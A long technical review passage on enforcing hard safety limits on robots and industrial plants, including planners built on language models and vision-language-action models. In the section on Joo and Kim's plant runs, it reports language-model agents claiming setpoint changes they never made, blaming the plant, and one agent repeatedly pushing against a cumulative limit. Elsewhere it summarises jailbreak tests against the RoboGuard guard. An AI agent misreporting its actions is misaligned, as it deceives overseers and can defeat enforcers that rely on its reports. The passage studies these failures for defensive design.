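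Morales-Cuadrado, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-RAX*, added such a check to an existing planning method called reachability-based trajectory design (RTD). Standard RTD calculates in advance where a robot could go on each of many possible manoeuvres, and enlarges those regions to cover the worst tracking error. This makes planning fast, but the robot may refuse to drive through a gap that is wide enough. RTD-RAX leaves out the enlargement and uses the regions only to propose a manoeuvre. It then checks that manoeuvre in four steps:

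1. Draw a box around the possible present states, allowing for measurement error and the robot's size.
2. Move the box's upper and lower bounds forward in time, allowing for the disturbance measured now.
3. Reject the manoeuvre if the box, or the space it sweeps between two time steps, touches an obstacle.
4. Try to repair a rejected manoeuvre by slowing down, then by steering against the disturbance, then by planning again with a larger buffer. If nothing works in time, carry out the fail-safe manoeuvre.

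In a simulated course with three gates, disturbances pushed a small robot towards the obstacles. The robot hit the first one under standard RTD but reached the goal under RTD-RAX. A planning cycle took 10.63 ms on average with RTD-RAX, compared with 9.39 ms for standard RTD. Verification and repair took 6.4 ms per cycle, but the total rose by only 1.24 ms because the optimisation took 0.5 ms without enlarged regions, instead of 6.5 ms. Adding the check to a planner without that saving would lengthen each cycle by nearly the full 6.4 ms.

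Morales-Cuadrado and colleagues assumed that the robot measured the disturbance perfectly, so their experiment doesn't test the wet-floor problem, in which the cart can't measure the disturbance until it brakes. They give no rates of false alarms or missed dangers and leave tests on real robots to future work. For their delivery robot, Jäger and colleagues worked out in advance how each backup controller recovers, then used that profile during operation to decide which states were safe. This kept the calculation short.

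### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A learned component can fail on inputs unlike its training data. A detector for such inputs typically converts each camera image into a list of numbers, measures how far that list is from those of the training images, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also causes more false alarms.

Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar images and only 1% of familiar ones. The cart processes five images a second, so it would get a false alarm about every 20 s. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, only about one alarm in twelve is genuine. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove many false ones, but it would add 0.4 s to the delay, and false alarms often occur in a row anyway because successive images are so similar.

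Unfamiliar inputs aren't necessarily dangerous, either. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) points out that even a very simple neural network can handle some of them without failing. The paper proposes predicting the machine's path and scoring it against a rule in signal temporal logic, so that the alarm depends on danger rather than unfamiliarity. Danger is a better thing to monitor, but the model that predicts the path is itself learned and could be wrong in the same unfamiliar conditions.

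An alarm also has to lead to a recovery in time. Even a detector with a high detection rate may be useless if the cart crosses the line before the brakes come on. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that evaluations report the delay, the false alarms, how often recovery succeeds, and how often the machine completes its task.

### What a conformal guarantee promises

Many of these monitors need an error bound, such as the 0.2 m for the forecast above. Conformal prediction calculates one from past errors without assuming that they follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. The engineer chooses an acceptable miss rate ε, collects n past errors, sorts them, and takes the one at position

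k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

With 99 past errors and a miss rate of 5%, k is 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error. If the next error comes from the same conditions as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls within the first 95 is at least 95%.

The promise requires more past errors as the miss rate falls. A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 past errors, and 1 in a billion requires nearly a billion. The 20 trial stops described earlier support a claim of only about 95%, because the longest of 20 stops exceeds the next one with probability 20/21.

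The guarantee is also an average over conditions. Suppose 10% of the cart's trips are on a wet floor. A bound that holds on 99% of dry trips and 59% of wet ones still meets a 95% target overall. For someone standing below the dock on a rainy day, though, the bound holds only 59% of the time. Calibrating wet and dry trips separately would fix this, provided the cart can detect whether the floor is wet.

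The hardest condition to satisfy is that future errors resemble past ones, because calibration itself may change the machine's behaviour. Dixit and colleagues call this closed-loop distribution shift. Enlarging the boxes around furniture changes the robot's route, and the new viewpoints can produce errors that the calibration data did not contain. Because they calibrated on the worst viewpoint in each room, their bound holds whichever route the planner picks. They set the bound so that the target holds with 99% confidence despite the limited number of sample rooms. They could not check every position in a room, so they checked a fixed set. At a miss rate of 5%, the robot may still overlook an obstacle somewhere in one room out of twenty, and the guarantee covers only rooms like those in the sample.

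Adaptive conformal inference does not require conditions to stay the same. It widens the bound after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success, so the long-run miss rate approaches the target. But with a 5% target and five checks a second, the cart would average one miss every 4 s, and the misses could all come in a row before the bound is wide enough. The standard method also counts a 1 cm miss and a 1 m miss equally, a weakness that *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) addresses. Conformal bounds are useful for deciding when to slow down, but a hard limit at a loading dock also needs a worst-case figure or an independent sensor.

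### Testing a trip that hardly ever acts

The enforcer can also fail without anyone noticing. If a planner keeps a reactor well below its trip temperature for years, the trip valve never moves, and nobody learns that it has seized. The better the planner, the longer such a fault stays hidden. Plants therefore run proof tests, in which staff deliberately trigger the protection and check that it works. (These have nothing to do with mathematical proofs.)

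Suppose the valve develops a hidden, dangerous fault once in 100 years on average. If staff test it every T years, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 years on average, so the chance that the valve fails when the plant needs it is about

λT/2

where λ is the rate of hidden faults, here 0.01 per year.

| Test regime | Chance of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| Full test every 3 months | 1 in 800 |
| Full test every year | 1 in 200 |
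| Full test every 5 years | 1 in 40 |
| Yearly test that finds 90% of faults, full overhaul every 10 years | About 1 in 105 |

Testing every five years instead of every year drops the trip from SIL 2 to SIL 1, even with the same hardware. The last row shows why the test has to cover the whole chain. If a technician sends a false temperature signal and the right lamp lights up, that tests the electronics, but the valve may still be stuck.

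Testing too often can leave the plant less protected. If each test disables the trip for 8 hours while the reactor keeps running, monthly tests leave it disabled for about 1% of the year. That alone is worse than the 1 in 200 from yearly testing. Staff can avoid this by testing during a shutdown or by installing a second valve that protects the plant during tests.

The cart is easier to test. At the start of each shift, it can brake fully in an empty area and compare its stopping distance with the figure in its envelope. The test takes seconds and reveals gradual wear before the brakes fail.

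### Keeping the numbers and the machine in step

Limits are easy to change, but the changes are hard to trace afterwards. Suppose a technician raises the cart's braking figure from 2 to 2.5 m/s² for a trial with new tyres, then refits the old tyres and forgets to change the figure back. The cart now reserves 0.20 m to stop from 1 m/s when it needs 0.25 m, and the error doesn't show until the cart reaches the line.

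Version control prevents this by storing every limit with its unit, the calculation behind it, the conditions it assumes, and the name of the person who approved it. At start-up, the enforcer can compare a checksum of its settings with that of the approved version and keep the machine from moving if they differ. EU law already requires machinery to log new versions of safety software, but logging does not prevent mistakes.

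*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends the same treatment for the contracts between learned and conventional components, which should change along with the model, its training data and its operating conditions. What the team has to check again depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New planner | Loads, top speed and acceleration; how often the enforcer intervenes |
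| New perception network | The error bound, with fresh calibration data |
| New tyres or brakes | Stopping distances |
| Building work | The map, against the site |
| New enforcer code | The code and its timing, and the proof if the formula has changed |

A team that replaces the perception network cannot keep the old conformal bound. Even if the new network is more accurate on average, its errors may be larger in the places that matter. If a new planner misbehaves and the team restores the old one but keeps the new limits, the cart runs a combination that nobody has tested, so it is safer to release and withdraw the planner, limits and maps as a set.

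### Why staff switch safeguards off

A verified, well-maintained safeguard does nothing if somebody has disabled it. In a 2006 study, Germany's statutory accident insurers estimated that staff bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines at least some of the time. Staff usually have an ordinary motive, such as saving time. If a light curtain stops a robot cell needlessly 12 times a shift and each restart takes two minutes, the crew loses 24 minutes a shift, while taping over the sensor takes one minute.

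Staff sometimes bypass a safety check because faulty equipment makes it hard to run the plant otherwise. After an explosion killed two workers at a Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia in 2008, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that operators had bypassed an interlock meant to keep chemicals out of a vessel until it was hot enough. The vessel's heater had long had difficulty reaching that temperature, so operators had come to use the bypass to start the plant.

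Engineers bypass safeguards too. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. Uber's software also delayed emergency braking for one second after detecting a hazard, because its developers worried about false alarms. In Volvo's simulations, the disabled system would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Uber had in effect removed an independent barrier and relied on the safety driver to replace it. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because of distraction, and listed Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor.

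Needless stops give people a reason to bypass a safeguard, and punishing them does little while that reason remains. It works better to treat each needless stop as a fault, record its cause, and fix the most frequent causes, for instance by moving a sensor that keeps detecting passers-by. The designers of the F-16's ground collision system put avoiding nuisance activations ahead of preventing crashes for the same reason. Coded switches, which a spare magnet can't operate, also help, but a crew under enough pressure will find another way round them.

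Cleaning, repairs and fault-finding sometimes require a bypass, so the machine should provide a safe one. For example, a supervisor could suspend the cart's edge sensor for 15 minutes, during which the cart moves at no more than 0.3 m/s and only while someone holds down an enabling switch. When the time runs out, the sensor turns back on automatically, and the cart has to pass a brake test before it returns to full speed.

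## Do the limits hold when the planner is a language model?

An enforcer can compare a proposed acceleration with the cart's distance and speed. A planner built on a language model may instead produce a sentence, a short program or a tool call (a structured request, such as "set speed to 1 m/s", that other software carries out). People may also state the rules in words, and a rule such as "keep clear of anyone working nearby" doesn't specify a distance.

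The physics is the same when the planner is a language model, so the proof about d ≥ v²/4 still holds if the planner's sentence eventually becomes an acceleration and the filter checks that acceleration. The danger is that a designer checks only the words, or nothing. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) describes an existing interface in which a language model changes settings on a spray-coating machine. The interface has no safety check between the model and the machine's controller, although its designers note that one could be added.

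### One command, two correct answers

Consider the command "set machine speed to 100 RPM" on a machine with a light curtain, a sensor that detects when something breaks a beam of light. If the beam is clear, the machine may run. If a person's arm is in the way, the speed must be zero. A checker that sees only the command receives exactly the same input in both cases, so a fixed answer is wrong in one of them. Guessing doesn't help either. If the checker allows the command with probability q, the expected number of correct answers over the two cases is

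q + (1 − q) = 1

The cart has the same problem, because "drive forward at 1 m/s" is fine 5 m from the line and unacceptable at 0.3 m. A more capable model can't solve it, since the input doesn't include the cart's distance from the line.

Taukoor and colleagues built 15 such pairs from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Four open-weight models judged each case with the command alone, then with the machine's rules added, then with its current state as well. A pair counted only if the model got both answers right:

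| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The three successes without the state came from random variation between replies to identical prompts. Ordinary accuracy would have hidden the problem. Given only the commands, the larger Mistral model refused everything and the smaller one allowed everything. They were right in 33 and 17 of the 50 cases, respectively, only because 33 of the cases were unsafe.

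A short program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right. This does not independently prove safety, because the same rules defined the correct answers. But once the rules and the state are available as data, there is little reason to ask a language model to compare them. In the last column, Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of cases even though it had all the information it needed.

Filters that look for harmful text do no better on such commands. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 whose danger depended on the machine's state. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of 49 harmless commands. A command's wording can reveal some hazards, such as a request to bypass a safeguard, and a permitted range is enough to catch a speed that is always too high. With the ranges in its prompt, Mistral 7B refused 32 of 35 out-of-range commands, up from 8 without them, but ordinary code that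 compares two numbers would refuse all 35.

A safety instruction in the prompt also had mixed results. When the same model translated commands into machine actions, the instruction stopped 23 of the 30 out-of-range actions the model had previously proposed, but none of the ten actions that rested on an unsupported claim of approval.

These tests are small, and the team wrote most of the cases itself. It ran no commands on a machine and used models well behind the current leaders. Newer models would probably do better when given the state, but the impossibility result for planners that lack the state applies to them too.

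The test also supplied complete and current states, but on a real machine the state goes out of date while the model computes its answer. Suppose the cart is 4 m from the line and moving toward it at 1 m/s. If the model takes 3 s to answer "continue at this speed", the cart is 1 m from the line when the answer arrives. The enforcer therefore has to check the command just before the cart carries it out, and again in every control cycle while the command runs.

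### A correct diagnosis with a bad remedy

In process plants, a language model often advises an operator instead of moving valves itself. Tests of such models commonly check whether they identify the fault. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) argues for judging the proposed action separately. A model may recognise that a reactor has lost its cooling, then recommend a step that relies on a suspect flow meter, breaks a procedure or comes too late.

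ADMITBench converts each recommendation into a structured record and puts it through five gates:

| Gate | Question |
|---|---|
| T0 | Is the record complete and valid? |
| T1 | Is the evidence sound and consistent with the state of the plant? |
| T2 | Does the record address the hazard well enough to justify the action? |
| T3 | May this planner take this action under the procedure? |
| T4 | Are the predicted physical consequences acceptable over a set period? |

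A recommendation that fails any gate gets no score at all. Those that pass all five receive

A = 0.15s₁ + 0.15s₂ + 0.20s₃ + 0.30s₄ + 0.20s₅

where s₁ to s₄ grade the quality of the answers at gates T1 to T4, and s₅ grades how useful the action is. Each runs from 0 to 1. Without the gates, a recommendation with full marks for everything except its physical consequences could score 0.70. The gates prevent that trade, as a hard limit would.

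The framework also defines three levels of authority: advising, proposing actions for a person to approve, and acting within a fixed envelope. Authority can narrow during an incident, but it can't widen just because the model's output calls for a bolder step. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as proper actions, and in one distillation column case, the model must escalate because it lacks the authority to act.

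The August 2026 release covers two plants, both described by the same team, and reports no results for any model. It evaluates recommendations offline, so it can help plant operators choose an adviser but doesn't stop a bad command. Its evaluations also depend on how well engineers have described the plant.

### Fourteen runs on a real plant

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let language-model agents change settings on real equipment. An agent here is a model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools. The plant, at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, supplies very dry air to a test chamber, and several research groups use it daily. The agents could change its setpoints, the target values that its controllers try to reach, only through a safety layer. For every command, the layer checked in order whether:

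1. the run allowed changes to that setpoint;
2. the new value was within its permitted range;
3. a person had recently changed anything on the plant;
4. the change respected limits on its size, on the total change per hour and overall, and on the waiting time between changes.

If a command passed, the layer wrote the value to the plant and read it back. It logged every command, including those it refused.

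In eight runs, the agents had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber to between −24 and −21 °C. In the other six, they had to warm the chamber by 0.6 ± 0.3 °C. They could change only one setpoint in each run. They knew the goal but not which setpoint they could change or its limits, and had to learn both from refusals.

Of the 61 commands that reached the layer, it refused 25:

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
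|---|---|
| The run did not allow changes to that setpoint | 15 |
| The change would exceed the cumulative limit | 9 |
| The single step was too large | 1 |

Two further commands named a setpoint that the plant doesn't expose for writing, and other software rejected them before they reached the layer.

Some of the 41% of commands that were refused may not have been dangerous. Eleven of the 15 forbidden setpoint changes concerned the chilled water, which the plant's guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply air. Those changes may have been sensible engineering, but the agents weren't authorized to make them. The refusals at the cumulative limit are more worrying because one agent kept requesting changes after reaching it, until five refusals in a row ended the run.

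The agents still reached the target in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs took 15 to 21 minutes from the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs took 57 to 65 minutes. The other two temperature runs started with a chamber that earlier experiments had left too warm. In one, the agent issued no command for three hours, and the other was the run that ended after five refusals, so neither shows whether the target was reachable. Every setpoint change during the runs went through the layer. The agents could evidently do useful work under strict limits, but without comparison runs there is no way to know what harm, if any, the layer prevented.

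The agents' own reports were much less reliable than the layer's log. In at least four runs, they reported setpoint changes they had not made. In one temperature run, an agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. It saw twice that the setpoint hadn't moved, and both times it blamed the plant.

Joo and Kim also measured how many of the agents' factual claims were unsupported by the prompt or by tool outputs from the same turn. With the open-weight model GLM-5.2, the share was 24% to 68% per run. With gpt-5.6-sol, which took readings from the plant in every turn, it was 4% to 19%. That model was also one of the two judges, though the judges' scores agreed closely from run to run. In two runs with GLM-5.2, the software put current readings in every prompt and prompted the model again when it answered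 without calling a tool. The share was then 31% to 38%, compared with 47% to 59% in similar but longer runs.

A planner's false reports become a physical hazard if the enforcer relies on them. Suppose the enforcer limits each setpoint change to 1 °C and takes the current setpoint from the planner's reports. The real setpoint is 17 °C, but the planner has falsely reported raising it to 18 °C and then 19 °C. If the planner now requests 20 °C, the enforcer calculates a change of 1 °C and allows what is actually a 3 °C change. The enforcer therefore has to take its readings directly from the plant. Investigators also need the enforcer's log, because the planner's reports may describe events that never happened.

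Even this plant's layer would miss some dangerous changes. Its four checks cover the setpoint, recent changes and human activity, but not the temperature or humidity of the air. A change that is safe on most days but dangerous at a particular temperature or humidity would pass, just as the machine-speed command would without the light-curtain reading. To catch it, the plant would need another rule based on a direct measurement, or an interlock in its controller.

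### Robots with rules that people wrote

An enforced numeric limit holds if the enforcer has the right state, a correct model of the machine and working brakes. Enforcing a rule that a language model has translated from words also requires the translation to be correct.

*SafeTap*, by Rodríguez and Sánchez, uses a language model to translate instructions but not safety rules. In their simulation of a four-legged robot, the model turns an instruction such as "trot slowly and turn left" into a 17-bit code for gait, speed, turning and posture. A shield, like the one for the loading bay, then checks the code against formulas the researchers wrote, such as a speed limit on slippery ground. There are only 131,072 possible codes, so the shield covers every output the model could produce, however strange the instruction.

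Each setting ran for 480 scenarios of 20 s:

| Source of instructions | Violations without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 495 | 0 |
| A language-model planner | 560 | 0 |
| The same planner, told why the shield corrected it | 356 | 0 |

The shield took about 0.1 ms per step, compared with 3.6 ms for the translation. In a separate test with vague or eccentric instructions, the shield cut the average speed from about 11 to 7 on a scale of 0 to 15. Rodríguez and Sánchez don't report how often the robot completed a task, so it is unclear how much the shield reduced useful work.

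The zero violation counts are close to inevitable, because the shield enforced the same rules that defined a violation, and the simulator gave it exact information about the ground. A real robot would first have to detect that a floor was slippery. The language model may also misinterpret the instruction, in which case the shield ensures only that the wrong movement obeys the rules.

### Filters for vision-language-action models

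A vision-language-action model converts camera images and an instruction directly into small movements of a robot arm. Its output is already numerical, so a barrier filter can correct it. The difficulty is telling the filter what to avoid. If the instruction is "pick up the bowl", the arm must touch the bowl but avoid the milk carton beside it.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS, which uses a vision-language model to identify the one object most likely to be in the arm's way. A detector finds that object in the images, and AEGIS uses depth-camera data to place an ellipsoid around it. The barrier filter then keeps a second ellipsoid, around the gripper, from touching the first. The arm's planner, π0.5, needs no retraining, and the filter adds less than half a millisecond per step.

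AEGIS locates the obstacle only at the start, so its ellipsoid is soon in the wrong place if the obstacle moves. Two filters from 2026 update obstacle positions as the robot works. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small part of π0.5's internal attention pattern shows which object the robot is about to approach. Its filter treats every other object as an obstacle and updates all the positions at each step. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a filter that follows one named obstacle by tracking points on it from image to image. This filter also guards the wrist and forearm, which can knock over a glass even when the gripper misses it.

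All three used π0.5 as the baseline, but on different sets of simulated tasks, so the rows are not a ranking:

| Filter | Obstacles | Collisions without → with filter | Task success without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Still | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Park and colleagues | Moving | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Mostly moving | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |

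In Park and colleagues' scenes with moving obstacles, a filter that assumed the obstacle stayed at its starting position still allowed collisions in 70.8% of episodes, hardly better than no filter. Agarwal and Raghunathan tested AEGIS on obstacles that were mostly moving and found a collision rate of 35.7%. With their own filter on a real arm, the arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes, down from 11, but completed placements fell from 13 to 11.

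Filtering can help the arm complete its task, because knocking something over may hide or block the object it needs. But on the longest tasks, AEGIS reduced success from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues note that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in π0.5's training data, where the model may behave erratically.

A collision rate of 27% to 31% is a large improvement but far from a hard limit. The AEGIS theorem guarantees that the gripper won't hit the obstacle if the software identifies the right object and the ellipsoid fully encloses it. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to perception errors. Agarwal and Raghunathan's results suggest that better perception wouldn't be enough. In one condition with a moving obstacle, the collision rate was 22.4% with camera data and 18.4% when the simulator supplied the obstacle's exact shape and motion.

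Part of the reason may be that Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded and uses an approximate model of how the links move. It also sends the planner's original command to the arm when it can't find a safe one. A hard limit has to block the command in that case, as Park and colleagues' filter does by making an emergency stop.

Park and colleagues' filter has a different weakness, because it uses the planner's attention to determine which object to leave unprotected. If π0.5 is about to reach for the wrong object, its attention will probably be on that object, and the filter will stop protecting it. It would be safer to keep a list of things, such as a person's hand, that the filter always treats as obstacles, regardless of the planner's attention.

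### Rules that a model translates

Engineers have good reason to translate rules into formulas automatically, because they can't write formulas in advance for every room and object a robot might meet. "Do not block exits" can't become a formula until somebody has decided which doorways are exits, and the answer differs in every building. The right rule can also depend on the job. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery robot, which should stay out of a construction site, and a disaster-response robot, which may have to enter one.

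The RoboGuard system starts from a few general rules, such as not harming anyone. As the robot maps its surroundings, a second language model applies each rule to the objects on the map and writes the result in temporal logic. An ordinary program then checks the planner's proposed actions against those formulas and replaces any plan that breaks one. The second model doesn't receive the user's prompt, so a hostile user can't give it instructions directly.

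Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with prompts designed to make a GPT-4o planner cause harm. In simulation, RoboGuard cut the share of cases in which the robot carried out an unsafe plan from 92.3% to 2.3%, and the robot completed all the harmless tasks with or without it. The unsafe share rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see the guard's internal state. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 hostile prompts worked without RoboGuard and none worked with it, though a sample this small is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 8% with the guard.

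The checking program always enforces the formulas it receives, so its guarantee depends on how accurately the second model translates the rules into formulas. One experiment varied the translation while keeping the checking program the same. When the model had to write formulas without first reasoning through each rule, unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, and making its output more random raised them to 25.7%. In one example, the model omitted the rule about a person and barred the robot from a doorway it was allowed to pass through.

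RoboGuard also depends on its map. In one trial, the robot's task was to find a person and collide with them. The map showed no people at first, so RoboGuard had no rule to protect them. The rule appeared once the robot detected somebody, which was early enough in that trial but would be too late if a person stepped out from behind a shelf.

A translation can look right and mean the opposite. Suppose a site manager types, "When no truck is at the dock, enter the bay only if the gate is closed." For those times, the correct formula is

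□(cart enters → gate closed)

If the model swaps the two halves, the formula becomes

□(gate closed → cart enters)

This version lets the cart drive through an open gate towards the drop, and the shield would enforce it exactly as written. Small error rates also add up. If a model translates each rule correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a set of ten rules has about a 10% chance of containing at least one mistake.

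Giving a learned filter the limit in words, without a formula, has worked less well. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a filter that takes a limit such as "avoid the milk box" along with the camera images. In a pick-and-place task, it reduced the collision rate from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt the robot removed fell from 62% to 6%. The filter distinguished named objects from others and partly worked on objects it hadn't seen in training. Tabbara and colleagues state that it gives no guarantee.

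They also asked eleven vision-language models whether an image showed a violation of a stated limit. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly classified 95.2% of the safe images but detected only 56.4% of the violations. Another model detected 85.6% of the violations but raised false alarms on nearly two-thirds of the safe images. A monitor that misses 44% of violations is far less reliable than a protective stop is expected to be. Google DeepMind has since released a successor to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which may do better.

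A model can also apply a correct rule to the wrong object. In six of 624 simulated episodes, the model that named the obstacle for Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter chose a plausible but wrong phrase, so the filter guarded a different object. The overall collision rate didn't show these mistakes.

One way to reduce the risk is to give the model a smaller job. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists the hazards in a command and matches them to templates that people wrote. Fixed rules then reject the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented, put it on hold if critical information is missing or no template fits a listed hazard, and otherwise authorise it with the templates' conditions attached. But if the model fails to list a hazard, the rules can't account for it and authorise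 the command.

If the rules can be settled before operation, it makes sense to use a model only to draft the formulas. An engineer can then list the combinations that matter and check each one. The loading bay has four, and checking them shows at once that the swapped formula allows entry through an open gate. The approved formula can go under version control with the other limits.

Rules that a model writes during operation should only add restrictions to the hard limits, never relax them. A mistaken restriction can still cause harm, for instance by barring a robot from the only doorway out of a fire. The machine therefore needs a way to reach its fallback condition that no such rule can block.
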